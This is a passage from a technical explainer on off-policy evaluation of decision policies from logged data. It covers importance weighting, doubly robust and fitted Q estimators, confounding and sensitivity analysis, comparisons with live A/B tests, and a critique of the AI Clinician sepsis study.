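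Large sets of actions create the same problem. If the logging system chose uniformly at random among K actions, a policy that always picks the same action in a given situation matches only about one record in K. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, a paper from the online marketplace Thumbtack, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) find that the resulting noise can be much larger than any plausible improvement. They also warn that a badly computed bootstrap interval can make every candidate policy look significantly better when none is. The bootstrap recomputes an estimate on many random resamples of the log, and the spread of those estimates shows the uncertainty. Reporting an interval for their mean instead is a mistake, because drawing more resamples can shrink that interval even though the log has not grown.

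One response is to cap large weights, which lowers variance but introduces some bias. Another is to choose the logging policy with the evaluation in mind. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* simulates a target policy that picks evenly among the 10 best of 10,000 items. A uniform logging policy shows one of those 10 items once in 1,000 records on average. A logging policy that concentrated on the 10 items with the highest noisy reward estimates achieved the same accuracy with 1,000 records as uniform logging did with 100,000.

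With a well-chosen logging policy, reweighting can estimate the target policy's value more precisely than running the target policy itself. For a yes-or-no reward, the best logging probability for each action is proportional to its target probability times the square root of its success rate. Suppose the target policy sends each of two replies half the time, and users click after them with probabilities 0.04 and 0.64. Running the target policy gives an estimate with a variance of 0.224 per session, while logging the replies 20% and 80% of the time, respectively, and reweighting gives 0.134. Choosing these logging probabilities requires a good idea of the success rates in advance.

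### Fitted models and the doubly robust estimator

Instead of reweighting rewards, an evaluator can predict them. The direct method fits a model q̂(x, a) of the expected reward to the log and averages its predictions for the target policy's actions:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_a π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a)

A reward model never divides by a small probability, so its estimates usually have much lower variance than importance weighting. But the model may be wrong in a way that more data would not fix, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. Saito, Aihara and colleagues add in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* that it is hard to tell from the data how misspecified the model is. Both approaches do worse when there are many actions. Aouali (2026) explains in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* that the log then holds few or no examples of many actions, so a reward model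 has to extrapolate and importance weighting has high variance.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighted records to correct them:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σ_a π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ [rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

If the model is right, the bracket averages zero and the correction does nothing except add noise. If the weights are right, the correction estimates the model's average error and removes it. To see both cases at once, let q be the true expected reward and μ̂ the logging probability that the evaluator uses. The expected estimate minus the true value is

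Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a|x) [q̂(x, a) − q(x, a)] [1 − μ(a|x)/μ̂(a|x)]

Each term is a product of an error in the reward model and an error in the logging probability, so the sum is zero if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are exactly right.

When the model and the estimated logging probability are both slightly wrong, the product of their errors is often small. Suppose the model predicts 0.50 clicks after B when the truth is 0.60, and the evaluator believes the service sent B 12.5% of the time instead of 10%, which makes the weight 8. The direct method gives 0.50, and importance weighting gives an expected 8 × 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.48. The doubly robust estimator gives an expected 0.50 + 8 × 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.58. But if both are badly wrong, the product can be large.

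A good model also reduces the variance but cannot eliminate it. For always-B with the correct weights, the variance of the doubly robust estimator is 2.4 + 9e² per record, where e is the model's error in predicting clicks after B. A model that predicts 0 gives 5.64, the same as importance weighting, while a perfect model gives 2.4. The remaining 2.4 comes from noise in the users' clicks, which the weight of 10 still magnifies. Saito and colleagues note that a misspecified model can make the estimator less accurate than importance weighting alone.

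If the same records are used to fit the model and to correct it, the correction can miss errors caused by fitting noise. Agarwal and Kakade describe the usual remedy, which is to split the log in half, fit a model on each half, evaluate each model on the other half, and average the two results.

All these estimators give the value of a fixed policy. Some systems keep learning from users, and a single average does not show how fast they improve. An evaluator can test such a system by replaying a log of uniformly random actions one record at a time. If the learner would have chosen the logged action, it receives the logged reward and updates. Otherwise, the evaluator discards the record. With K possible actions, this replay keeps about one record in K, so Lee and colleagues use it only to compare the shape and order of learning curves.

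### Comparing two policies on one log

Developers often need to know only which of two policies is better, and a log can be surprisingly good at this when the policies are similar. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* gives the importance-weighted estimate of the difference in value between policies π₁ and π₂:

Δ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π₁(aᵢ|xᵢ) − π₂(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)

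An action that both policies take with the same probability has weight zero, so its noise drops out.

Suppose the help service considers sending B 20% of the time instead of 10%, and the true gain in clicks is 0.01. In 1,000 records from the current policy, each B record has weight 1 and each A record has weight −0.11, which gives the estimated gain a standard error of about 0.008. A live test comparing average clicks, with 500 users on each policy, would have a standard error of about 0.032, so it would need roughly 15 times as many users to match the log's precision. For a policy that always sends B, the live test is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.031 compared with 0.073 from the log.

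Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, found the same effect in a constructed test environment. They compared two fairly similar algorithms in 10,000 trials, using either averages from a simulated A/B test or importance weighting on data from one of the algorithms. The A/B averages picked the worse algorithm in 27.49% of trials, and importance weighting did so in 9.05%. The estimates of each algorithm's value were less precise when made from logged data. But both estimates used the same records, so their errors tended to be in the same direction, and much of the error cancelled in the comparison.

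The same idea can improve live tests. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) presents an estimator that reuses records across the two groups of a test when their policies overlap and uses the ordinary difference in averages otherwise.

### Sequences of decisions

When a session has several steps, each action can change the situations that follow. Let h_t be everything recorded before action a_t. Under the target policy, the probability of a whole session is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. The logging policy gives the same product with its own action probabilities. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the evaluator can reweight sessions without modelling the environment. For a session of H steps this gives

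J(π, R) = E_log[ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_H × total reward], with ρ_t = π(a_t|h_t)/μ(a_t|h_t)

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) derives this formula from sequential ignorability, which extends the assumption of no hidden common cause to every step of the session.

The difficulty comes from multiplying the weights. Suppose the target policy always takes one particular action in each situation and the logging policy takes that action half the time. Each ρ_t is then 2 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The product is 2^H if all H actions match, which happens with probability 1/2^H, and 0 otherwise. The mean squared weight is therefore (2^H)²/2^H = 2^H. For 20 steps it is 1,048,576, so the effective sample size is about one per million logged sessions.

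The standard error calculated from the log may not show that the estimate is unreliable. A log of 1,000 such sessions has a 99.9% chance of containing no complete match, in which case the importance-weighted estimate and its standard error are both exactly 0.

If the two policies are more alike, the variance grows more slowly but still exponentially. A mean squared weight of 1.1 per step compounds to 6.7 over 20 steps and to nearly 14,000 over 100. Per-decision importance weighting reduces the problem by weighting each reward only for the actions taken up to that point, since later actions cannot have affected it. A reward at the end of a session is still multiplied by the full product of the weights. The evaluation of the health coach avoided long products by treating each turn as a separate decision, and its report does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value.

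Fitted Q evaluation is the counterpart of the direct method for sequences. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the target policy afterwards. The calculation starts with Q₀ = 0 everywhere. In each round, the evaluator fits a new function Q_k to predict, for every logged step from s to s′,

r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q_{k−1}(s′, a′)

The first round estimates the immediate reward, the second adds the expected reward one step later, and so on. The final estimate averages Q over the starting situations and the target policy's first actions. This procedure can combine steps from different sessions. In the 20-step example, 1,000 sessions contain about 10,000 steps where the logging policy took the target policy's action, and all of them are useful even if no session matches the target policy at every step.

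The fitted function must be accurate for the actions the target policy takes. *RoboFQE* (2026) used fitted Q evaluation on logged robot trajectories. Its estimates were close to the truth for trained policies, whose actions the data covered. A policy that moved at random had a true score of zero on every task, but received estimates of roughly 0.18 to 0.25 on one set of tasks and 0.36 to 0.55 on two others. These estimates were at least as high as those for trained policies.

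Taking a value directly from a learned Q-function without refitting it can be even worse. In about 450 runs on the stroke data, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* found that these values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. This is probably because training favours actions whose value the function overstates, just as training in a simulator favours actions that the simulator's errors make look better.

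The doubly robust estimator also extends to sequences. It averages the following quantity over sessions, where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions:

V̂(s₀) + Σ_t γ^t ρ₀…ρ_t [r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

The bracket compares the model's prediction with what happened one step later. If the action probabilities are correct, the weighted sum removes the model's average error. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that the estimator was much more accurate than importance weighting on benchmark problems while remaining unbiased. The estimator still contains the products of weights, so its variance can be high for long sessions with noisy rewards, even when the model is good.

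### Weighting by occupancy

The product of weights compares entire histories, but the value depends only on how often the target policy visits each pair of situation and action. With d_π and d_μ for the occupancies under the two policies,

J(π, R) = Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) R(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} d_μ(s, a) [d_π(s, a)/d_μ(s, a)] R(s, a)

An evaluator who knows the ratio in brackets can weight each logged step by it. Suppose the next request never depends on earlier replies and the logging policy again takes the target's action half the time. The occupancy ratio is then 2 for the target's action and 0 for others at every step, however long the session. The mean squared weight is 2, compared with about a million for entire 20-step histories.

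The log does not contain the occupancy ratios, so the evaluator has to estimate them. Occupancies satisfy a balance equation:

d_π(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d_π(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

That is, the visits to a situation come from sessions that start there or arrive from somewhere else. The evaluator replaces each term with a weighted average over logged steps and looks for a function ω(s) = d_π(s)/d_μ(s) that makes the two sides agree. The final weight on a step is ω(s) times the usual importance weight for its action. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) traces this family of methods to work published in 2018 and calls it marginalised importance sampling.

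These methods need stronger assumptions about the environment. The recorded situation must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next, because the balance equation treats all visits to it alike. If a robot's log omits its speed, for example, two visits to the same position may lead to different places. Weighting by entire histories does not require the recorded situation to be complete in this way. The function chosen for ω must also be flexible enough to represent the true ratio. The logging policy must have tried the target policy's actions and also reached the target policy's situations often enough. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) notes that much of the earlier theory depends on a strong version of this last condition, which it calls strong distributional overlap.

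### Tests against known values

Researchers can measure the accuracy of these estimators in simulated environments, where they can find a policy's true value by running it many times. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight environments. They designed six of the environments themselves, which let them vary conditions such as session length and randomness. The other two were standard tests, the control problem Mountain Car and the Atari driving game Enduro. Sessions ranged from 2 to 1,000 steps. In each experiment, they generated a log with one policy, estimated another policy's value from the log, and compared the estimate with the average of 10,000 direct runs. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

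No method won consistently. The table shows how often the recommended methods came within 10% of the best performer.

| Method | Type | Share of conditions near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | mixes fitted values with doubly robust correction | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | fitted values | 23.7% |
| Occupancy weighting | estimated occupancy ratios | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | mixes fitted values with doubly robust correction | 17.3% |
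| Q(λ) | fitted values, looking several steps ahead | 15.0% |
| Per-decision self-normalised weighting | importance weights only | 4.7% |

Fitted Q evaluation did best when data were scarce. The mixed methods did better when the model could not represent the true values, including in an environment where the researchers hid part of the situation from the estimators. All methods were less accurate when sessions were long or the two policies differed greatly, and long sessions reduced accuracy most for the methods that used importance weights. The simpler forms of weighting rarely did best overall but were reasonable choices when sessions were short and the policies were similar. The log and the direct runs came from the same simulated world, so these experiments measure estimation error but not the effect of a change in the population.

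A policy's value is easier to estimate from logged decisions in one-step problems. Lee and colleagues simulated five groups of users and five messages, each suited to a different group. Users responded to the matching message with probability 0.40 and to any other with probability 0.15, so matching messages to groups doubled the average response. They logged 60,000 events with messages chosen uniformly at random and split them between training and evaluation. The doubly robust estimate of the learned policy's gain was 104%, close to the true gain of 100%.

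The Open Bandit Dataset allows a similar test with real customers. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each recommendation to one of two policies: one that chose items uniformly at random, and one that used Thompson sampling, which favours items likely to do well but keeps trying uncertain ones. Saito and colleagues published more than 26 million records from three campaigns, including the probability of each choice. Researchers can therefore estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and check the estimate against the actual rate.

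In the campaign covering all items, users clicked 0.35% of the time under the random policy and 0.50% under Thompson sampling. The random policy's log held 1,374,327 records and 80 items. A new policy that picked a single item for each user would match about 17,000 of those records. At a click rate of 0.50%, these would contain about 86 clicks, giving a standard error of 11% of the click rate. This is enough to detect a difference as large as the 43% between the two original policies, but not an improvement of 5%. Because the site displayed three items at once, estimates from the dataset also assume a form of consistency, that a click depends only on an item and its position, not on the items beside it.

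### Comparisons with live experiments

A live test also checks whether the assumptions hold well enough in the product. Some comparisons called "online" do not check this. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026), for example, the online stage is a simulation whose environment matches the offline data, so it tests only whether the method is consistent with itself.

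*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) compares importance-weighted estimates of clicks with live results at the advertising company Criteo. Criteo's system chose the layout of banner advertisements and received several million clicks a day. It made 5% of its choices uniformly at random and the rest with probabilities that favoured promising layouts, which gave good coverage. The table gives the estimates and live results as percentages of clicks under the existing policy. The standard method predicts clicks directly, and the new method learns to recognise which layout led to a click.

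| Policy | Estimate from the log | Live A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, fewer features | 94% | 92–95% |
| New method, fewer features | 99% | 98.0–99.0% |
| New method, all features | 101.5% | 100.4–100.5% |
| Standard method, trained on a quarter of users | 99.5% | 99.5–99.7% |
| New method, trained on a quarter of users | 100.4% | 100.0–100.2% |

The estimates from the log were right about which policies would lose clicks and roughly right about how many, but they were less accurate about gains. For the best policy, the estimated increase was 1.5%, about three times the increase in the live test. The estimate for the smaller gain in the last row was also too high. The table gives no error margins for the estimates, so chance may explain part of these differences. Still, an error of one percentage point matters much more when a policy would gain less than 1% of clicks than when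 it would lose 6%.

In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed particular rows of titles from its home page. They compared their self-normalised estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed such rows, and found an R² of 0.8212 (a correlation of about 0.91 if the fit was an ordinary straight line). To control the variance, they capped extreme probabilities and required at least 100 observations per row. A high R² supports using the estimates to rank rows, but it may not show whether the predicted losses were the right size. They also tried several estimators before choosing this one. If they used the same 11 tests to choose it, the agreement will be somewhat lower on new tests.

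Fitted Q evaluation has been checked against live results on a smaller scale. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with four decisions from live A/B tests of policies that reward users for watching advertisements. In all four cases, the policy favoured in the live test also scored higher on both fitted Q evaluation and a second offline score. Random guesses would match all four decisions one time in 16. The evaluation data were collected after the training period and before the live tests ended, so the offline and live populations were closely aligned. The paper does not claim that either score is an unbiased estimate of live performance.

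Gilotte and colleagues also report a failure. They trained a policy to maximise the importance-weighted estimate, and the same kind of estimate on held-out data showed a confident improvement over the existing system. But when they deployed the policy, its performance did not match the estimate. They suspect that showing one banner slightly changed how users responded to later ones, which the one-step analysis ignores, but they could not fully explain why this policy was affected more than the others.

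## When logged data cannot answer the question

The estimators in the previous section are accurate on average only if their assumptions hold. An evaluator can detect some failures of these assumptions from the log, but others are undetectable however many records it contains.

### Actions missing from the log

The help service's log contains no sessions with reply C, so the click rate of the policy "always send C" could be anything from 0 to 1. For a policy that sends B half the time and C half the time, the B half contributes 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 and the C half contributes between 0 and 0.50, so the policy's click rate is between 0.30 and 0.80. A longer log would give a more precise click rate for B, but the interval would still be 0.50 wide because half of the policy's choices are missing from the log.

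The estimators return a single number anyway. The true click rate of the half-B, half-C policy is 0.775, but importance weighting gives each B record a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and its estimate has an expected value of 0.30, the bottom of the interval. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the expected shortfall is the reward the target policy would earn from actions the logging policy never takes, which here is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The paper describes this as underestimation, which is right when rewards cannot be negative. When the reward is a penalty, the same error makes the policy look better than it is. If the service scored each harmful reply as −1, importance weighting would count the harm from replies missing from the log as zero.

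The other estimators replace the missing data on C with an assumption. The self-normalised estimator returns 0.60, as if users responded to C as they do to B. A fitted model has to extrapolate to C, and if it predicted the overall click rate of 0.51 there, it would give 0.555. The doubly robust estimator would give the same answer on average if the model were right about B, because the log has no C records to correct the model's prediction for C.

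An evaluator who knows the logging probabilities can detect this failure by averaging the importance weights. If coverage holds, the average is close to 1 over a large log. Here it is 0.5, the share of the target policy's choices that the log covers.

Very rare actions are harder to handle. Suppose the service sends C once in 100,000 sessions. Coverage holds, but a log of 10,000 sessions will probably contain no C. If it contains one, and the user clicked, that record has a weight of 50,000 and adds 5 to the estimate, even though the true value cannot exceed 1.

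### Systems that log without randomness

Many systems always take the same action in the same situation. Tanaka and colleagues explain that large industrial systems often work this way because choosing randomly among so many actions would be inefficient and risky. The log then shows how a new policy would perform only where that policy takes the same action as the old one. If the help service always sends A for billing questions and B for technical faults, its log contains many examples of both replies but no evidence of how well B works for billing questions. A model can estimate this only by assuming that the two kinds of request are alike.

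Rankings make the problem worse because each action is an ordered list. Tanaka and colleagues give an example with three items, which can be ordered in six ways. The logging policy always shows the same order, and the new policy shows that order only 10% of the time, so 90% of the new policy's choices are missing from the log.

Their method gets around this by using the randomness in what users click, since a user may click any item in a list even if the list never varies. It weights the outcome after each click (a purchase, for instance) by the probability that the user would click that item under the new policy, divided by the probability under the logging policy. In the example, users click the third item with probability 0.20 under the logging policy and 0.48 under the new one, so the outcome after each such click gets a weight of 2.4.

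The estimate is unbiased if users sometimes click, under the old policy, every item they would click under the new one, and if the outcome after a click depends only on the user and the item, not on the rest of the list. In tests with deterministic logging, the method had much less bias than the usual estimators. But it requires an estimate of how often users would click an item in positions where this system never showed it to them, which shifts part of the extrapolation from the reward model to the click model. The method also cannot evaluate reply C, which nobody has ever had the chance to click.

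### Causes missing from the log

Suppose a hospital's records show whether doctors treated each patient and whether the patient survived. Half the patients are severe cases, but the records do not show which.

| Patients | Share treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mild | 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Treatment helps both groups. Treating everyone would give a survival rate of 0.775, and treating no one would give 0.65. But in the log, four out of five treated patients are severe cases, while four out of five untreated patients are mild ones. The survival rate is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67 among treated patients and 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.80 among untreated patients. An evaluator who compared only these two rates would conclude that treatment causes 13 more deaths per 100 patients, when it actually prevents 12.5.

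More data would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. With a million patients, the standard error of the 0.67 is below 0.001. No test on these records can expose the mistake, because a second hospital, where the conclusion is correct, could have a log that looks exactly the same. Its patients would all be alike, survive with probability 0.67 if treated and 0.80 if not, and receive treatment on the toss of a coin. If the first hospital had recorded severity, weights of 1.25 for treated severe patients and 5 for treated mild ones would have given the right answer, 0.775.

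Severity is a confounder here because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) stress that statistics alone cannot verify that a dataset contains every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the records include everything doctors acted on.

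### Sensitivity analysis

If an evaluator cannot rule out a hidden cause, they can still ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. One approach is to assume a limit on how far a patient's real probability of treatment can differ from the probability in the log. Half the hospital's patients received treatment, so the odds in the log are 1 to 1. The evaluator assumes that each patient's odds, given everything the doctor knew, differ from these by at most a factor of Γ. The patient's probability of treatment, e, then lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ), and the correct weight, 1/e, lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ.

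The correct weights must also average 2 among the treated patients, because these make up half of all patients and have to stand in for everyone. To find the highest survival rate compatible with the log, the evaluator gives the largest weights to patients who survived and the smallest to those who died, while keeping the average at 2. With Γ = 2, the weights range from 1.5 to 3, so a third of the treated patients can have a weight of 3 if the rest have 1.5. If that third consists entirely of survivors, the value of treating everyone is

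0.5 × [1/3 × 3 + (0.67 − 1/3) × 1.5] = 0.753

The lower bound of 0.505 comes from giving the large weights to the patients who died. The same calculation on the untreated patients bounds the value of treating no one.

| Γ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 0.670 | 0.800 |
| 1.5 | 0.588 to 0.725 | 0.750 to 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.505 to 0.753 | 0.700 to 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.419 to 0.794 | 0.500 to 0.875 |
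| No limit | 0.335 to 0.835 | 0.400 to 0.900 |
| True value | 0.775 | 0.650 |

The intervals start to overlap at Γ = 1.65. Beyond that, an evaluator can no longer conclude from the log that withholding treatment is better. In the example the true Γ is 4, because the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, and the intervals for Γ = 1.5 and Γ = 2 miss both true values. An evaluator cannot estimate Γ from the log. They can compare it with the effects of recorded factors, for instance by checking how much the odds of treatment change with age, but a hidden factor may affect the odds more than any recorded one. With several decisions in a row, the uncertainty compounds because the weights multiply.

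The E-value summarises the same idea in one number. It is the smallest association, as a risk ratio, that a hidden cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, it equals RR + √(RR(RR − 1)). Treated patients in the hospital's log die 1.65 times as often as untreated ones, which gives an E-value of 2.7. Severity's associations with treatment and death both exceed that. Severe cases are four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and they die six to eight times as often as mild cases given the same care.

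A large E-value does not guarantee that an estimate is sound. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* compared a learned policy with doctors' drug choices for 44,894 stroke patients. With one reward function, fitted Q evaluation estimated a gain of 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) with an E-value of 18.37. The study then subtracted from each patient's outcome the part that a model could predict from their condition on admission. The estimated gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

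That drop is informative because subtracting a quantity that depends only on a patient's initial condition changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it should not change the true difference between two fixed policies. The most likely explanation is that the fitted function had not adjusted properly for severity, even though severity was in the data. However, the revised reward also omitted a separate penalty for death, which may explain part of the drop. The E-value could not have detected a failure to adjust for recorded information because it concerns only unrecorded causes. The study also calculated the E-value by dividing the gain by its standard error, so the 18.37 partly reflects how precise the estimate was.

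Some questions remain open even when there are no hidden confounders. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguish between asking how new patients would fare under a policy and whether a particular past patient would have survived under a different one. Suppose a perfect randomised trial finds survival rates of 0.775 with treatment and 0.65 without. The share of patients who survive only because of treatment could then be anywhere from 12.5% to 35%, depending on how many die only because of it. No patient receives both options, so narrowing this range requires further assumptions about how the treatment works. Parbhoo and colleagues argue that when the data cannot determine the quantity of interest, researchers should say which extra experiment or expert knowledge would.

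### Populations and people that change

An unbiased estimate for last year's patients can be wrong for next year's. Suppose the hospital treats everyone, but the share of severe cases rises from 50% to 80%. The survival rate falls from 0.775 to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67. If the log records severity and survival within each severity group stays the same, the evaluator can correct for this by weighting severe patients by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and mild ones by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The evaluator can do this before deployment because the weights depend on the new patients' severity but not their outcomes.

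It fails if the treatment itself starts to work differently, for example because bacteria become resistant to a drug. Comparing early and late records of similar patients can reveal such a change during the logging period, but not after it ends. Dropping old records helps but makes the estimate less precise. The stroke study, for instance, restricted its main analysis to the 35% of patients in the registry who were admitted after a 2018 update to the Korean guidelines.

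A new policy can also change how people behave. Suppose, in a variant of the help service, that users click "solved" with probability 0.95 the first time they receive reply C, but with probability 0.40 afterwards, because they have learned that the fault does not clear. Each user has ten sessions. If the service sends C at random in 5% of sessions, about 80% of the C records are first encounters, and the average click rate after C is about 0.84. Under always-C, only one session in ten is a first encounter, and the click rate is 0.46.

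An evaluator can detect this if the log identifies returning users, because they click less often after a second C. To estimate the value of always-C, the evaluator must then treat a user's ten sessions as one sequence of decisions. Hardly any user will have received C ten times in a row, so the log again lacks coverage of the policy.

Logged data can also mislead when one user's outcome depends on what other users receive. Suppose the service adds a fourth reply, offering a call from an engineer, and sends it at random to 50 of 1,000 users a day. The engineers can make 100 calls a day, so they reach everyone who gets the offer and solve 90% of those users' problems. If all 1,000 users got the offer, the engineers would reach only 100 of them and solve 9% of all problems, but an estimate from the log would be 90%. Randomisation does not prevent this error, and the log shows no sign of it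 because demand never exceeded capacity. Applying the new policy to a whole region at once would reveal more, although each region would then count as roughly one observation.

### The AI Clinician and sepsis

Several of these problems occurred together in a well-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from medical records. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed a policy that recommends a dose of each every four hours, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

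The researchers built the policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. A clustering algorithm sorted patients' measurements into 750 states, and five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. To avoid recommending treatments that the data barely covered, the researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They built 500 versions of the policy, selected the one with the best lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients, and then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals.

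Self-normalised importance weighting gave the new policy a median value of 84.5 on the second dataset, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's value was on average reliably higher than human clinicians', and called for prospective trials. In the university's less cautious announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton reported that the system could predict the best treatment strategy.

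By a rough calculation, the new policy's estimated value of 84.5 implies that almost no patients would die, unless the policy also shortened the records. That is hard to believe of any change in fluids and vasopressors. Hospital mortality in the second dataset was 16.4%, which corresponds to a value of 67.2 before discounting. The doctors' value of 56.9 is about 85% of that, roughly the effect of a discount factor of 0.99 on a reward that arrives after 16 or 17 steps. With the same timing, a policy under which every patient survived would score about 85.

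The weights are one possible explanation. The researchers assumed for the evaluation that the policy would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and pick some other action the remaining 1%. If that 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, each time a doctor departed from the recommendation, the patient's weight became about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. The estimate would then depend mainly on patients whose doctors made nearly the same choices as the policy at up to 18 successive steps. There may have been few such patients, and their condition may have been unusually straightforward.

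Testing in other hospitals removed the bias from picking the best of 500 versions on the same data. It gives much less protection against confounding, because doctors everywhere treat sicker patients more aggressively. Confounding could also explain the link between low mortality and doses that matched the recommendations. If doctors departed from the usual doses mainly when a patient was doing badly for reasons missing from the records, that link would appear even if the recommended doses did no good.

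Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had described many of these difficulties a few months before the paper appeared. They built policies similar to the published one, which they did not evaluate itself, from the records of 19,275 patients in the same Boston database. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. Because the data contained almost no very sick patients who went untreated, the algorithm had almost no deaths to count against minimal treatment and many to count against the alternatives.

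The policies also depended heavily on how the algorithm summarised patients. With 100 clusters, repeating the analysis from different random starting points gave policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

Gottesman and colleagues then used 750 clusters and evaluated the resulting policies on 50 random splits of the data. Plain importance weighting gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The model-based estimates were much more stable but far too high. They went as high as 70, although a policy with no deaths and stays of the usual length would score about 50 with the discount factor used. With a self-normalised doubly robust estimator, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors' policy, but this estimator relied on the same model that had produced the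 inflated estimates. Self-normalised weighting without the model gave a wider spread of estimates, and the learned policy no longer seemed better.

Other researchers criticised the published system directly. Jeter (2019), for example, objected in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that machine learning in medicine had advanced with relatively little oversight. The system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, returned to their methods in a follow-up paper, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

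The records cannot establish whether the policy is better or worse than doctors, and the prospective studies planned since then had a different aim. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes two stages in British hospitals. The software first runs in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty. In the second stage, the doctors see the recommendations so that researchers can assess whether they find the tool acceptable and whether it is technically feasible. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for confirming, in four intensive-care units, that the software is robust and reliable in real time. A registry entry for the study, *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, lists an estimated enrolment of 15. A randomised trial would need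 about 10,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 16.4% to 14.4%.

### Collecting data that can answer the question

The most direct remedy is to randomise some decisions while the log is being made. If the help service sent C at random in 2% of sessions, 10,000 sessions would yield about 200 C records. The evaluator could then estimate the click rate after C with a standard error of about 0.015, whereas without those records it could be anything from 0 to 1. About 81 fewer problems would be solved, because C solves only 10% of them. Randomisation also deals with hidden causes, including ones nobody has thought of. If the hospital decided by coin toss whom to treat, severe cases would be equally common in both groups on average, and the logged survival rates would be near 0.775 and 0.65. Doctors can do this only when they are unsure which option is better.

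The best way to randomise actions depends on what the designer already knows. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* proves that choosing all actions with equal probability minimises the worst-case error when neither the target policy nor the rewards are known. When a firm has several candidate policies, the best allocation depends on the average of their squared probabilities for each action. Suppose one candidate always sends reply A, the other sends A and B equally often, and users like both replies equally. The mean squared probability is 0.625 for A and 0.125 for B. Taking square roots and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives logging probabilities of 69% for A and 31% for B. Averaging the two candidates' probabilities would send B only 25% of the time, which is too rarely to estimate the second candidate precisely.

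Using predicted rewards can improve the allocation further, but prediction errors raise the variance of the final estimate, so the paper recommends pulling the predictions towards their average. For firms that cannot deploy the optimal design, it suggests simpler rules that favour promising actions to an adjustable degree. At the extreme setting, these rules always choose the action that looks best, so the log contains no other actions.

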